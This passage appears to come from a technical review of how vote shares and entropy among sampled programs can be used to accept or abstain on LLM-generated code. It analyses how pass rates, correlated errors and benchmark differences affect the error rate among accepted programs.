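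The paper's summary reports a 53% relative improvement in the accuracy of these decisions to accept or abstain, from 41% to 63% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. The paper lists these accuracies under the 10% limit, but they only fit the acceptance rates at 5%. If they belong to the 5% limit, the figures for Qwen3-8B imply that 56% of the majority programs were correct, and that pooling raises coverage from 24% to 43% and reduces accepted error from 9% to 5%. The cut-offs come from the same labelled problems that produced the scores, so results on new tasks will probably be somewhat worse.

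### Passing doubtful tasks to a larger model

Wei and colleagues also used pooled entropy to decide when a larger model should take over. The first stage samples five programs each from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-Coder-30B. The models repair their programs using the problem's public tests, and the system discards any that still fail. It then computes a score:

score = 0.5 × (fraction of programs that pass the public tests) − 0.5 × (pooled entropy, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1).

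If the score is at least 0.30, the system returns a program from the largest group. Otherwise it passes the problem to a 485-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| First stage | Threshold | Coverage of first stage | Accepted error of first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | 0.20 | 81% | 18% |
| Two models | 0.30 | 70% | 8% |
| Two models | 0.50 | 55% | 5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B only | 0.30 | 77% | 13% |

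At the same threshold, a mixture of two models had a lower error rate among accepted programs than a single model, but it also accepted programs for fewer problems. Raising the mixture's coverage from 70% to 81% added mostly wrong programs, so the mixture may have had no advantage at the single model's coverage of 77%.

Entropy alone worked badly here. With a cut-off on entropy and no credit for passing the public tests, the first stage accepted answers to 74% of problems, and 26% of those answers were wrong. When only a few programs pass the public tests, they can easily agree. The full two-stage system solved 86.1% of the problems. The most accurate method that used only the large model solved 87.7%, with nearly three times as much computation.

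### When two models share errors

Adding a second model protects against shared mistakes only if the two models make different mistakes. Two models of the same family probably have similar training data, so one would expect them to give less protection. Wei and colleagues tested this with six pairs of models. The table gives the correlation between entropy and the average fraction of hidden tests passed (more negative is better).

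| Pair | First model alone | Second model alone | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Different families* | | | |
| Qwen3-8B and GLM4-9B | −0.674 | −0.737 | −0.740 |
| gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-Coder-30B | −0.596 | −0.668 | −0.712 |
| Qwen3-Coder-485B and gpt-oss-120B | −0.630 | −0.669 | −0.664 |
| *Same family* | | | |
| Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B | −0.686 | −0.674 | −0.704 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B and Qwen3-8B | −0.668 | −0.674 | −0.699 |
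| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | −0.669 | −0.596 | −0.675 |

Pairs of models from different families gained more over the first model alone (0.03 to 0.12) than pairs from the same family (0.01 to 0.03). Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that disagreement between models carries extra information. But in all three mixed-family pairs, the second model was already better than the first. Compared with the better model in each pair, the mixed-family pairs changed by 0.003, 0.044 and −0.005, and the same-family pairs gained 0.017, 0.025 and 0.006. These comparisons are rough, because the pooled score predicts the success of a different set of programs, but they give little support to the idea that the gains come from mixing families. The Qwen3-Coder-30B pair, which had the largest relative gain in the acceptance results at 5%, is also a same-family pair.

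Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They collected programs from 12 models for 224 contest-style problems, using five programming languages and three prompt styles. After removing programs that failed any of three basic tests, they checked whether pairs of faulty programs failed the same remaining tests. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, they should share F₁F₂/T failures on average. For example, two programs that each fail four of ten tests should share 1.6 failures.

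On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than this, and on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, 71.8% did. The overlap was greater within a model than between models, and it varied a lot between pairs of models. It was smallest for gpt-oss-120b with Gemini 2.0 Flash and largest among pairs of weaker models.

They also calculated how much a majority vote gained, as a fraction of what it would have gained if failures were independent.

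| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All with one style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| With at least two styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Varying the model helped much more than varying the prompt, and varying the programming language fell in between. Even so, the best pair of models did no better than the strongest model alone. Ron and colleagues found similar results. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

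Both studies may overstate the danger for a vote threshold. They count two programs as failing together even if their wrong outputs differ, while a behaviour group contains only programs with the same outputs. Different wrong outputs would lower the vote share and might cause the rule to abstain. Some tests are also harder than others, so some programs fail the same tests without making the same mistake. However, Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs and found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because they relied on overall quantities such as the size of a grid and ignored how its values were arranged.

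*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, but on multiple-choice questions instead of code. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers.

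More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where stronger models had more distinct failures. The tasks may explain the difference, because a multiple-choice question has only a few plausible wrong answers, while a program can be wrong in many ways. Nogueira and colleagues also left out the largest models. It is therefore still unclear whether today's strongest models would check each other's code well.

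### Rewarding a model for agreement

Some researchers use agreement to train models as well as to filter their answers. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model samples many answers to a task with no known solution. Training then treats the majority answer as correct and makes matching answers more likely.

Launer and colleagues tried this on LiveCodeBench with the small Qwen3 model from their voting experiment. A program earned a reward of 1 if its outputs matched those of the consensus program, and 0 otherwise. These are the results with 128 samples per problem during training:

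| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate of one sample | 30.8% | 36.9% |
| Pass rate of the program chosen by vote | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| Problems with at least one correct program in 64 | 48.9% | 45.0% |

The average sample improved, including on problems outside the training set, where a similar run raised the pass rate from 31.6% to 34.5%. But the model's best performance did not improve, and may have worsened slightly. The standard errors are as large as 4 points, so the last two declines could be due to chance, although both measures fell in all four training variants the team tried. Launer and colleagues blame agreement on incorrect programs, which earned rewards and so became more common.

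Such training should raise vote shares whether or not the majority is right. The gap between the average sample and the vote shrank from 10.4 points to 3.6, as expected if the samples became more alike. If they did, a threshold chosen before the training would be too lenient afterwards, though Launer and colleagues did not test this.

In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) also found wrong majorities outside code. On three mathematics benchmarks, the share of majority answers that were wrong "rises sharply with difficulty". They describe a feedback loop in which rewarding a popular wrong answer makes it more popular, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin.

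Rewarding a model for matching the majority of its own samples can reinforce wrong answers, but it doesn't always lower accuracy. On AIME 2024, the hardest of the three benchmarks, majority rewards raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 7.7% to 15.8%. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on harder multiple-choice mathematics questions, the same kind of training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 72.4% to 76.1% but lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's from 39.5% to 10.9%. A plausible explanation is that the smaller model's majority answers were wrong more often to begin with.

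Liao and colleagues tried to use outside evidence to keep a model from reinforcing its own errors. On a set of logic puzzles, rewarding the model for matching its majority answer lowered its accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%. When answers that passed a logic solver's check received extra votes, accuracy rose to 78.5%.

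## How the pass rate changes what a threshold delivers

Almost any threshold will let through some wrong majority programs. How often a user receives one also depends on how many of the majority programs were correct before filtering.

Let p be the pass rate of the majority program, T the true acceptance rate and F the false acceptance rate. The rule returns a correct program on a fraction pT of all tasks and a wrong one on a fraction (1 − p)F, so

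accepted error = (1 − p)F / ((1 − p)F + pT).

In the earlier ten-task example, p is 0.6, T is 4/6 and F is 1/4. The formula gives 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20%, which matches the count of one wrong program among five.

In this formula, p is the pass rate of the programs that won the vote, one per task, while pass@1 averages over all samples. In Ravuri and Amarasinghe's experiment on LiveCodeBench, 34% of samples passed but 49% of majority programs did. If T is 60% and F is 10%, accepted error is 24% when p is 34% and 15% when p is 49%, so someone who uses a published pass@1 as p may expect too many errors. They may also expect too few, because voting lowers the pass rate when wrong majorities are common.

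### The same filter at three pass rates

Suppose a threshold accepts 60% of correct majority programs and 10% of wrong ones on every set of tasks. The table shows the results for 1,000 tasks.

| Pass rate | Correct programs returned | Wrong programs returned | Coverage | Accepted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 510 of 850 | 15 of 150 | 53% | 3% |
| 35% | 210 of 350 | 65 of 650 | 28% | 24% |
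| 6.5% | 39 of 65 | 94 of 935 | 13% | 71% |

These pass rates are close to real pass@1 figures. In Ravuri and Amarasinghe's tests, GPT-4o scored 84.9% on HumanEval and 34% on LiveCodeBench. Rathnasuriya and Yang measured 6.5% for CodeLlama on BigCodeBench.

The threshold and signal quality are the same in all three rows. The filter is six times as likely to accept a correct program as a wrong one, so it divides the number of wrong programs per correct one by six. At a pass rate of 85%, that number falls from 0.18 to 0.03. At 6.5%, it falls from 14.4 to 2.4, so wrong programs still outnumber correct ones.

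The formula can also be turned round to find how good a filter has to be. To keep accepted error at or below a target e, the ratio T/F must be at least

((1 − p)/p) × ((1 − e)/e).

For a target of 5%, this is about 3.4 at a pass rate of 85%, 35 at 35% and 273 at 6.5%.

A ratio of 35 is hard to reach. In Wei and colleagues' results on LiveCodeBench, scores based on program behaviour had ratios between about 4 and 14 when the false acceptance rate was held at 5% or 10%. At a pass rate of 35%, those ratios would give an accepted error of between 34% and 11%. Stricter thresholds might have higher ratios, but they would also return fewer correct programs.

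Ravuri and Amarasinghe's results on 212 LiveCodeBench problems allow a rough estimate of T and F at three thresholds. The majority program was correct on 108 problems and wrong on 104. They chose thresholds to keep the error rate at or below 0%, 1% and 2%, which returned 33, 54 and 78 correct programs. They describe these limits as error rates among returned answers, but the numbers only fit if they are percentages of all problems. With 54 correct programs returned, a single wrong one would already make accepted error 1.8%, above the 1% limit. As percentages of all 212 problems, the 1% and 2% limits allow up to two and four wrong programs.

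| Limit on wrong returns | T | F, at most | Accepted error at p = 51% (measured set), at most | Same T and F at p = 85% | Same T and F at p = 6.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 50% | 1.9% | 3.6% | 0.7% | 36% |
| 2% | 72% | 3.8% | 4.9% | 0.9% | 43% |

So the "2%" threshold may have an accepted error of nearly 5%, even on the problems used to choose it. The zeros in the first row are also less certain than they look, because they come from only 104 wrong programs and a threshold chosen after seeing the results.

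### Too permissive or too conservative

A threshold is too permissive for a set of tasks if its accepted error on those tasks is above the target error. It is too conservative if a lower threshold would return more correct programs and still meet the target.

The next table uses made-up acceptance rates and assumes they are the same on an easy benchmark with a pass rate of 85% and a hard one with a pass rate of 35%.

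| Threshold | T | F | T/F | Accepted error, easy tasks | Accepted error, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 85% | 30% | 2.8 | 5.9% | 40% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 20% | 3.8 | 4.5% | 33% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 10% | 6 | 2.9% | 24% |
| 0.70 | 45% | 4% | 11 | 1.5% | 14% |
| 0.80 | 30% | 1.5% | 20 | 0.9% | 8.5% |
| 0.90 | 20% | 0.5% | 40 | 0.4% | 4.4% |

If the target is 5%, a threshold of 0.60 is too low for the hard tasks and higher than necessary for the easy ones, where 0.50 would also meet the target. If the target is 1%, 0.60 is too low for both.

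Someone who tuned the threshold on the hard tasks to meet a 5% target for accepted error would choose 0.90. On 1,000 easy tasks, this would return 170 correct programs and about one wrong program. A threshold of 0.50 would return about 638 correct programs and 30 wrong ones, and still meet the target. The stricter threshold discards 468 more correct programs to avoid 29 wrong ones. Conversely, a threshold of 0.50 chosen on the easy tasks would have an accepted error of 33% on the hard tasks.

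At a pass rate of 6.5%, none of the thresholds in the table meets the target, since even a threshold of 0.90 has an accepted error of 26%. At a pass rate of 95% or more, returning every program meets the target, so any threshold that withholds a correct program is too conservative.

The strongest current models are often in this last position on contest problems. *PerfArena* (2026) reports models' pass rates on 99 LeetCode problems, each tried in seven programming languages. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate was 100% on easy and medium problems and 99% on hard ones. GPT-5.4 mini, a weaker model, had a pass rate of 99% on easy problems, 94% on medium ones and 73% on hard ones, but only 24% on the three number theory problems.

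These figures show how much the pass rate can vary within one benchmark, although they are not pass rates of majority programs. If a filter for GPT-5.4 mini had a T of 60% and an F of 10% throughout, its accepted error would be about 2% over all 99 problems, 6% on the hard ones and 35% on number theory. A threshold that looks safe on average could be far too permissive for a user who mostly asks for number theory programs.

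### When the acceptance rates change too

So far, T and F have stayed fixed while the pass rate changed. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their paper on incoherence, reports roughly this pattern on MBPP and HumanEval. On each benchmark, the check caught about two-thirds of the tasks with errors, but where the samples agreed, the remaining error was 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval.

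Most of this gap existed before the check. The average error over all tasks was 30% on MBPP and 11% on HumanEval. The check cut the odds of an error (the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error) by a factor of 1.9 on MBPP and 2.4 on HumanEval. These figures count errors per input instead of per program, so they are not quite accepted error, but they show a similar filter producing very different results because the starting error rates differed.

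Two kinds of change, or shift, can make a threshold perform differently on a new set of tasks:

- **Mix shift:** the proportion of correct majority programs changes, but correct programs have the same distribution of vote shares as before, and so do wrong ones. T and F then stay the same at every threshold.
- **Vote shift:** correct programs, wrong programs or both have a different distribution of vote shares. For example, wrong programs might often reach a share of 0.8 on one benchmark and rarely on another. T and F then change, even if the pass rate doesn't.

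Statisticians have studied both mix shift and vote shift. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) calls mix shift "prior probability shift" and notes that others call it "label shift". *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) includes changes like vote shift under "concept shift", and reports that no known method for estimating class proportions was designed to handle concept shift.

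Mix shift alone rules out a universal threshold. Suppose correct programs are six times as likely as wrong ones to have a vote share of 0.70. A program with that share is then correct 97% of the time at a pass rate of 85%, but only 76% of the time at 35%. With pure mix shift, however, one can use the new pass rate to predict the accepted error and to correct a calibrated probability.

Vote shift makes that prediction unreliable. Medicine has the same problem with diagnostic tests, where T corresponds to the test's sensitivity, F to one minus its specificity and p to the share of patients who have the disease. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises treating sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes. But according to *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, their independence from the disease's frequency depends on the assumption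 that only having the disease affects the test result. The equivalent assumption for code is that only a program's correctness affects its vote share, and the task's difficulty makes no further difference.

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, show how badly the assumption that sensitivity and specificity stay the same across populations can fail. In their hypothetical example, a doctor wants to test patients of whom 10% have a bacterial infection. A study that compared hospital patients who had infections with patients from an orthopaedic clinic found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. At a 10% infection rate, a positive result would then be right 78% of the time. But a study in the general population found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which would make a positive result right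 only 50% of the time. The hospital study had fewer borderline cases, which are easier to misjudge.

A vote threshold could also look too good if a benchmark consists mostly of tasks that a model either nearly always solves or fails in many different ways, because correct and wrong programs will then have very different vote shares. A benchmark with more tasks in between would probably have a lower T, a higher F or both, even if its pass rate were the same.

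*Variation in Verification* (2025), which studied language models that judge whether answers are correct, provides some evidence of such changes. The judges accepted more of the correct answers as problems became easier, but their success at rejecting wrong answers did not vary predictably with difficulty. Wrong answers from stronger models were harder to detect. Votes may behave differently from judges, but these results suggest that T depends on the tasks and F on the model.

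Rathnasuriya and Yang's results include a more extreme case, although they ranked programs by token probability instead of vote share. On MBPP+, 46% of CodeLlama's programs passed, and 66% of its most confident tenth did. These figures imply that a correct program was about 2.3 times as likely as a wrong one to be in that tenth. If this ratio had held on BigCodeBench, about 14% of the most confident tenth would have passed there, but none did. Rathnasuriya and Yang advise against reusing a threshold for a different model or workload.

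The two shifts can also look the same to someone without labelled tasks. Suppose that T was 60% and F was 10% on the old tasks, and that the rule returns programs for 27% of the new ones. If only the mix has changed, the pass rate p must satisfy 0.60p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.27, so it is 34% and accepted error is about 24%. But coverage would also be 27% if the pass rate were 35%, T had fallen to 40% and F had risen to 20%, and accepted error would then be 48%. To tell these cases apart, the user would have to check whether some of the programs are correct.

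### Why AUROC hides the problem

AUROC compares a random correct program with a random wrong one, so it doesn't depend on how many there are of each. In the ten-task example, the correct program has the higher vote share in 19 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.79. If each of the four tasks with a wrong majority program occurred ten times, the correct program would have the higher share in 190 of 240 pairs, and the AUROC would still be 0.79. But at a threshold of 0.60, the rule would return four correct programs and ten wrong ones, and accepted error would rise from 20% to 71%.

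*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) found the same pattern in six classifiers. As the balance between the two classes changed, AUROC stayed mostly flat, while the share of positive predictions that were right changed a lot. The paper treats AUROC's stability as an advantage, which it is for comparing scores across datasets, but it means a high AUROC can accompany a high accepted error. In a simulation in *Metrics reloaded* (2022) with a rare positive class, AUROC was 0.95, but average precision, which summarises how often accepted cases are right across different cut-offs, was 0.32.

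For code, the pass rate could greatly change the share of accepted programs that are wrong. On LiveCodeBench in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, DSDE had nearly the same AUROC for GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.844) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.825), although their pass@1 was 31% and 83%. If the scores of correct and wrong programs follow bell curves of equal width, then with a cut-off that accepts 60% of correct programs, about 31% of accepted programs would be wrong for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 5% for Claude Opus 4.5.

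A change in the pass rate alone would not change AUROC, apart from sampling noise, so a clear difference in AUROC between two benchmarks means that the scores of correct programs, wrong programs or both are distributed differently. For GPT-4o mini, DSDE's AUROC was 0.09 higher on LiveCodeBench than on MBPP, a gap that is probably too large to be due to chance. Correcting for the pass rate would therefore not be enough to transfer a DSDE cut-off between these benchmarks.

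## Thresholds measured on different benchmarks

Ravuri and Amarasinghe applied the same functional clustering rule to HumanEval and LiveCodeBench and looked for the vote thresholds that kept wrong returns within 2%, 1% and 0%. All three thresholds were much higher on HumanEval, although it is the easier benchmark.

### One rule, two sets of thresholds

On LiveCodeBench, Ravuri and Amarasinghe used their pool of 100 programs from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, but on HumanEval they counted votes from only the 50 GPT-4o programs. Both models explained their reasoning before writing code, and GPT-4o alone wrote the test inputs. The table lists the thresholds from Ravuri's thesis and the number of correct programs the rule returned on LiveCodeBench. These counts leave out seven problems that accept several right answers.

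| Limit on wrong returns | HumanEval threshold | LiveCodeBench threshold | Correct programs returned, of 212 LiveCodeBench problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.70 | 0.34 | 78 (36.8%) |
| 1% | 0.76 | 0.45 | 54 (25.5%) |
| 0% | 0.84 | 0.57 | 33 (15.6%) |

On LiveCodeBench, wrong programs outnumbered correct ones below a vote share of 0.34, and no wrong programs appeared above 0.57. Because the limits are percentages of all problems, coverage is slightly higher than the values in the last column, at up to 26.4% for the 1% limit and 38.7% for the 2% limit.

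On HumanEval, at the 2% threshold, the rule returned a program for about 88% of tasks. It returned correct programs for 85.2% of tasks, about the same as GPT-4o's pass@1 of 84.9%. It also returned four wrong programs, which is 2.4% of the 164 tasks and about 2.8% of the returned programs, both slightly above the 2% limit.

Neither benchmark's threshold would work well on the other. A threshold of 0.57, which let through no errors on LiveCodeBench, would return at least the same four wrong programs on HumanEval. A threshold of 0.70 on LiveCodeBench would return at most 33 correct programs, compared with 78 at 0.34.

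The pass rate can't explain this difference. If correct and wrong programs had the same vote shares on both benchmarks, the lower threshold would be enough for HumanEval, since it has fewer wrong majority programs. Wrong programs must therefore have reached higher vote shares on HumanEval.

But the benchmark may not be the only cause, because the two votes used different pools of programs. Suppose 70% of GPT-4o's programs behave the same way and none of Claude 3 Haiku's programs match them. The vote share is then 0.70 among GPT-4o's programs and 0.35 in the mixed pool, which is almost exactly the gap between the two 2% thresholds. Such cases are probably common, since Claude 3 Haiku's pass@1 on LiveCodeBench was 22%, compared with 37% for GPT-4o. The experiment is good evidence against reusing a threshold in a different set-up, but it doesn't show how much of the gap would remain if both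 benchmarks used the same models.

### How firm the thresholds are

Ravuri and Amarasinghe chose each threshold on the same tasks they used to score it. The 0% threshold is just above the highest vote share of any wrong program, so no wrong program on those tasks can pass it. Almost any benchmark would have such a threshold, unless a wrong program had the highest vote share.

Even with a threshold fixed beforehand, 33 returned programs without an error would not establish an error rate near zero. If the true accepted error is e, the chance of seeing no errors in 33 programs is (1 − e)^33. This chance is above 5% for any e below 8.7%, so the result is compatible with a true accepted error of nearly 9%. Showing with the same confidence that accepted error is below 1% would take about 300 returned programs with no errors. At the 2% threshold, four wrong programs out of 82 would be compatible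 with a true accepted error of about 1% to 12%.

The 0% threshold also depends on very few tasks. When Ravuri and Amarasinghe dropped 14 problems on which the model had missed a constraint, they could return 54 correct programs without error instead of 33. At most two of those 14 problems could have caused the change, because the 1% limit allows only two wrong programs among the 54. One more unlucky problem in the benchmark could have moved the threshold just as far in the other direction.

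Leaving out the seven problems with several right answers matters even more. The table shows the results with these problems included and the thresholds chosen again.

| Limit on wrong returns | Correct returns without the seven | Correct returns with the seven |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78 of 212 (36.8%) | 68 of 219 (31.1%) |
| 1% | 54 of 212 (25.5%) | 36 of 219 (16.4%) |
| 0% | 33 of 212 (15.6%) | 33 of 219 (15.1%) |

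When the seven problems are excluded, the rule at the 2% limit returns a correct program slightly more often than a single sample would be correct (36.8% against 35.1%), but less often when they are included (31.1% against 34.0%). Excluding them is defensible because the method assumes one right output per input. But to exclude a new task, someone would first have to recognise that it allows several right outputs.

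The threshold lowers accepted error from 49% to at most 4.9%. This is a large improvement, though smaller than the one in the paper's summary, which gives a drop in the error rate of returned answers from about 65% to 2%. The 65% is the failure rate of a single random sample, and always returning the majority program already lowers it to 49%.

The thresholds would probably let through more errors than intended on new problems, as the cut-offs with a 5% limit did in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*.

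### Five models on LiveCodeBench

Ravuri and Amarasinghe also compared models, choosing for each one the threshold at which the rule returned as many correct programs as the model's pass@1. They reported the wrong programs it returned as a percentage of all problems. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Model | Correct returns | Wrong returns | Coverage | Accepted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
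| GPT-4.1 mini | 67.8% | 11.9% | 79.7% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.5% | 9.5% | 76.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 46.0% | 9.5% | 55.5% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 4.1% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 21.7% | 12.3% | 34.0% | 36.2% |

The paper calls GPT-4o the clear winner because it returned less than half as many wrong answers as any GPT-4.1 model. Its lead over GPT-4.1 in accepted error is much smaller, at 10.0% against 12.5%, and GPT-4.1 answered nearly twice as many problems. If a stricter threshold had cut GPT-4.1's coverage to GPT-4o's 41%, GPT-4.1 might well have had the lower accepted error.

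### What went wrong on LiveCodeBench

Ravuri and Amarasinghe read the failed programs and sorted them by cause. The number of problems they dropped for each cause gives these counts:

| Cause | Problems |
|---|---|
| Program too slow for the time limit | 52 |
| Wrong algorithm | 17 |
| Missed constraint in the description | 14 |
| Incomplete program, such as one that never prints its answer | 12 |
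| One-line slip, such as "<" for "<=" | 10 |
| Several valid outputs | 7 |

They conclude that the threshold effectively eliminates random errors and slips, and that misunderstandings account for what remains. This holds for the highest vote shares, but less clearly for lower ones. After they dropped the problems with several valid outputs, missed constraints or wrong algorithms, the rule could return only 78 of the 108 correct majority programs without an error. When they also dropped the incomplete programs and one-line slips, it could return all the remaining correct programs without an error. So programs with the same slip sometimes won a larger share of the vote than correct programs did on other tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such errors are random.

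Each benchmark has its own mix of these causes, which affects the vote shares that wrong programs receive and sometimes whether the hidden tests label a program correctly.

### Several valid outputs

Suppose a task is to return the most common words in a text, with no rule for ordering ties. For the text "pear fig", both ["pear", "fig"] and ["fig", "pear"] are right. If half the samples sort ties alphabetically and half keep the original order, each group gets about half the votes, and a threshold of 0.60 rejects both. If all the samples sort alphabetically but the hidden tests accept only the original order, the samples agree on a correct answer that is counted as an error.

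Something like the second case may have happened on LiveCodeBench. All seven excluded problems had a majority program that the tests marked wrong, and at least one of these programs had a vote share high enough to raise the 1% threshold.

Benchmark makers can screen out tasks with more than one correct output. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) excludes Codeforces problems that need a special judge, a program that decides whether an unusual answer is acceptable. It also runs ten correct human solutions to each remaining problem and checks that their outputs are identical. A threshold measured on problems screened this way will probably be too strict for everyday requests like those in BigCodeBench.

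### Wording that invites one misreading

The four wrong programs above the HumanEval threshold all came from misread descriptions:

- One task sorts numbers by the sum of their digits, where the first digit of a negative number counts as negative, so −12 has the sum −1 + 2 = 1.
- Another asks whether the length of the overlap between two intervals is a prime number. The length of (2, 3) is 1, but someone who counts the whole numbers in it gets 2.
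- A third asks whether a text ends in a single separate letter, and a space at the end matters.
- The last builds a calculation from a list of operators and a list of numbers, and multiplication must come before addition.

Ravuri and Amarasinghe added a clarifying sentence to each description, and the model then solved all four with a high vote share. They could write those sentences because they already knew which programs were wrong. However, the original descriptions contained examples that rule out these misreadings. In the calculation task, the result of 2 + 3 × 4 − 5 is given as 9, but working from left to right gives 15. Running the majority program on the examples in the prompt might therefore have caught the errors without rewriting the descriptions.

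Ravuri suggests asking the user a clarifying question whenever the vote share is below the threshold, and reports that early prototypes on HumanEval cut abstentions by about a third without adding errors. This would help when the samples implement different interpretations of a description, but it would not have helped with these four, because their vote shares were above the threshold.

HumanEval may be especially prone to shared misreadings because its descriptions are short. They average 231 characters and have no separate list of constraints, according to *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026). LiveCodeBench problems state the allowed range of each input, specify the output format and explain several examples. A low vote share can alert the user to a vague description, but only if the samples disagree about what it means. *Underspecification does not imply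 Incoherence* (2026) studies models that settle on a single reading, using versions of MBPP+, HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench that allow several interpretations.

### Small output ranges

Wrong programs for the interval task also get a larger vote share because the task returns only "YES" or "NO". For the overlap (0, 9), the correct length is 9. A program that counts the whole numbers from 0 to 9 gets 10, and one that counts only those strictly in between gets 8. If the task returned the length, these two programs and a correct one would form three separate groups. Since 8, 9 and 10 are all non-prime, all three programs return "NO". Two of the four HumanEval failures were on tasks with only two possible outputs.

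More inputs help, but less than on a task with many possible outputs. *CoSPlay* (2026), in which a model writes both programs and tests, proves that the largest group will be correct if there are enough random inputs and no wrong program gives any single output with a probability above some limit β. Any particular series of wrong outputs on R inputs then has a probability of at most β^R. If wrong programs answer "NO" 90% of the time, β is 0.9, so the bound is still 35% with ten inputs and takes 44 to fall below 1%. If the outputs were spread evenly over a thousand values, two inputs would lower the bound to one in a million.

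This argument covers only wrong programs that agree by chance. All programs in a vote run on the same inputs, so programs that share a mistake agree however many inputs there are. On a task with few possible outputs, wrong programs can agree for either reason, and a vote share of 0.60 is weaker evidence of correctness than on a task that returns long lists.

### Time limits

Contest problems set a time limit, so a correct method can fail because it is too slow. A program that compares every pair in a list handles ten numbers instantly but needs about 20 billion comparisons for 200,000 numbers. If the test inputs are short lists, the slow program will be in the same behaviour group as a fast one, and the rule may return either.

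Even official tests can miss such programs. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a submission that scored full marks on a problem from the USA Computing Olympiad, although it ended with a loop whose running time grew with the square of the size of the largest group of identical cows. An automated judge called ARBITER identified the loop and wrote an input with all 200,000 cows in one group, which made the program exceed the time limit. Random inputs would hardly ever have exposed the slow loop.

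On LiveCodeBench, slowness was by far the most common cause of failure. Surprisingly, when the other failures were excluded, the threshold could accept every correct program and reject all 52 slow majority programs, so every slow one must have had a lower vote share than any correct one. Ravuri and Amarasinghe say their method isn't designed to catch slow programs, and they don't explain this result. Problems that need a fast algorithm may be harder, so the sampled programs disagree more. Some programs may also have run out of time on the generated inputs.

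How a system records such timeouts can also change the vote share. *Semantic Voting* (2026) stops each program after five seconds and treats the timeout as part of the program's behaviour, so two programs that time out on the same input can still be grouped together. Code-MUE never counts two timeouts as agreement. With the same samples, slow programs would get a higher vote share under *Semantic Voting* than under Code-MUE.

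### The mix of difficulty

On 66 of the 212 LiveCodeBench problems, none of the 100 samples was correct. On another 38, at least one was correct but a wrong group won the vote. GPT-4o fails far fewer tasks on HumanEval, which may be why the failures there have such high vote shares. When tasks are well within a model's ability, it makes few random mistakes, and most of the remaining failures may come from descriptions that it misreads every time. Harder tasks also produce failures in which the samples disagree with each other, and a low threshold is enough to reject those.

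Difficulty also affects the threshold because Ravuri and Amarasinghe measure errors as a share of all problems, including those on which the rule abstains. With 212 problems, their 2% limit allows four wrong returns. If the benchmark had 100 more problems, all so hard that the rule abstained, the limit would allow six, and they could choose a lower threshold. The user would then receive more wrong programs under the same 2% limit. A limit on accepted error would avoid this because it doesn't count abstentions.

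### Weak hidden tests

All the error rates so far rely on the benchmarks' hidden tests, which sometimes pass wrong programs. To reduce this problem, the EvalPlus project created HumanEval+ in 2023, adding about 764 tests per task, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). The project made the new tests by altering existing inputs and looking for inputs on which programs gave different outputs. Ma and colleagues report that the added tests lowered pass rates by 15%. Ravuri and Amarasinghe used the original HumanEval, so some of the programs they counted as correct may well be wrong.

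Newer benchmarks have the same problem to a lesser degree. Ma and colleagues took 101 AtCoder problems from LiveCodeBench's sixth release and ran known wrong submissions on 40 tests per problem. LiveCodeBench's tests caught 78.9% of the wrong submissions, while tests that Ma and colleagues generated using correct and incorrect human solutions caught 93.4%. Average pass@1 was about a tenth lower on the stronger tests, and two models swapped places in the ranking. In *OJBench* (2025), another contest benchmark, every model's score also fell as the number of tests grew.

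Estimates of the share of passing programs that are wrong vary. The LeetCode check described earlier put it at 20% to 40%. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), where models repaired faulty programs, only 4 of 216 passing repairs (1.9%) were wrong. The paper suggests that this rate is low because the faulty programs were already nearly correct, and it cites a rate of 6.5% for ordinary code generation on LiveCodeBench.

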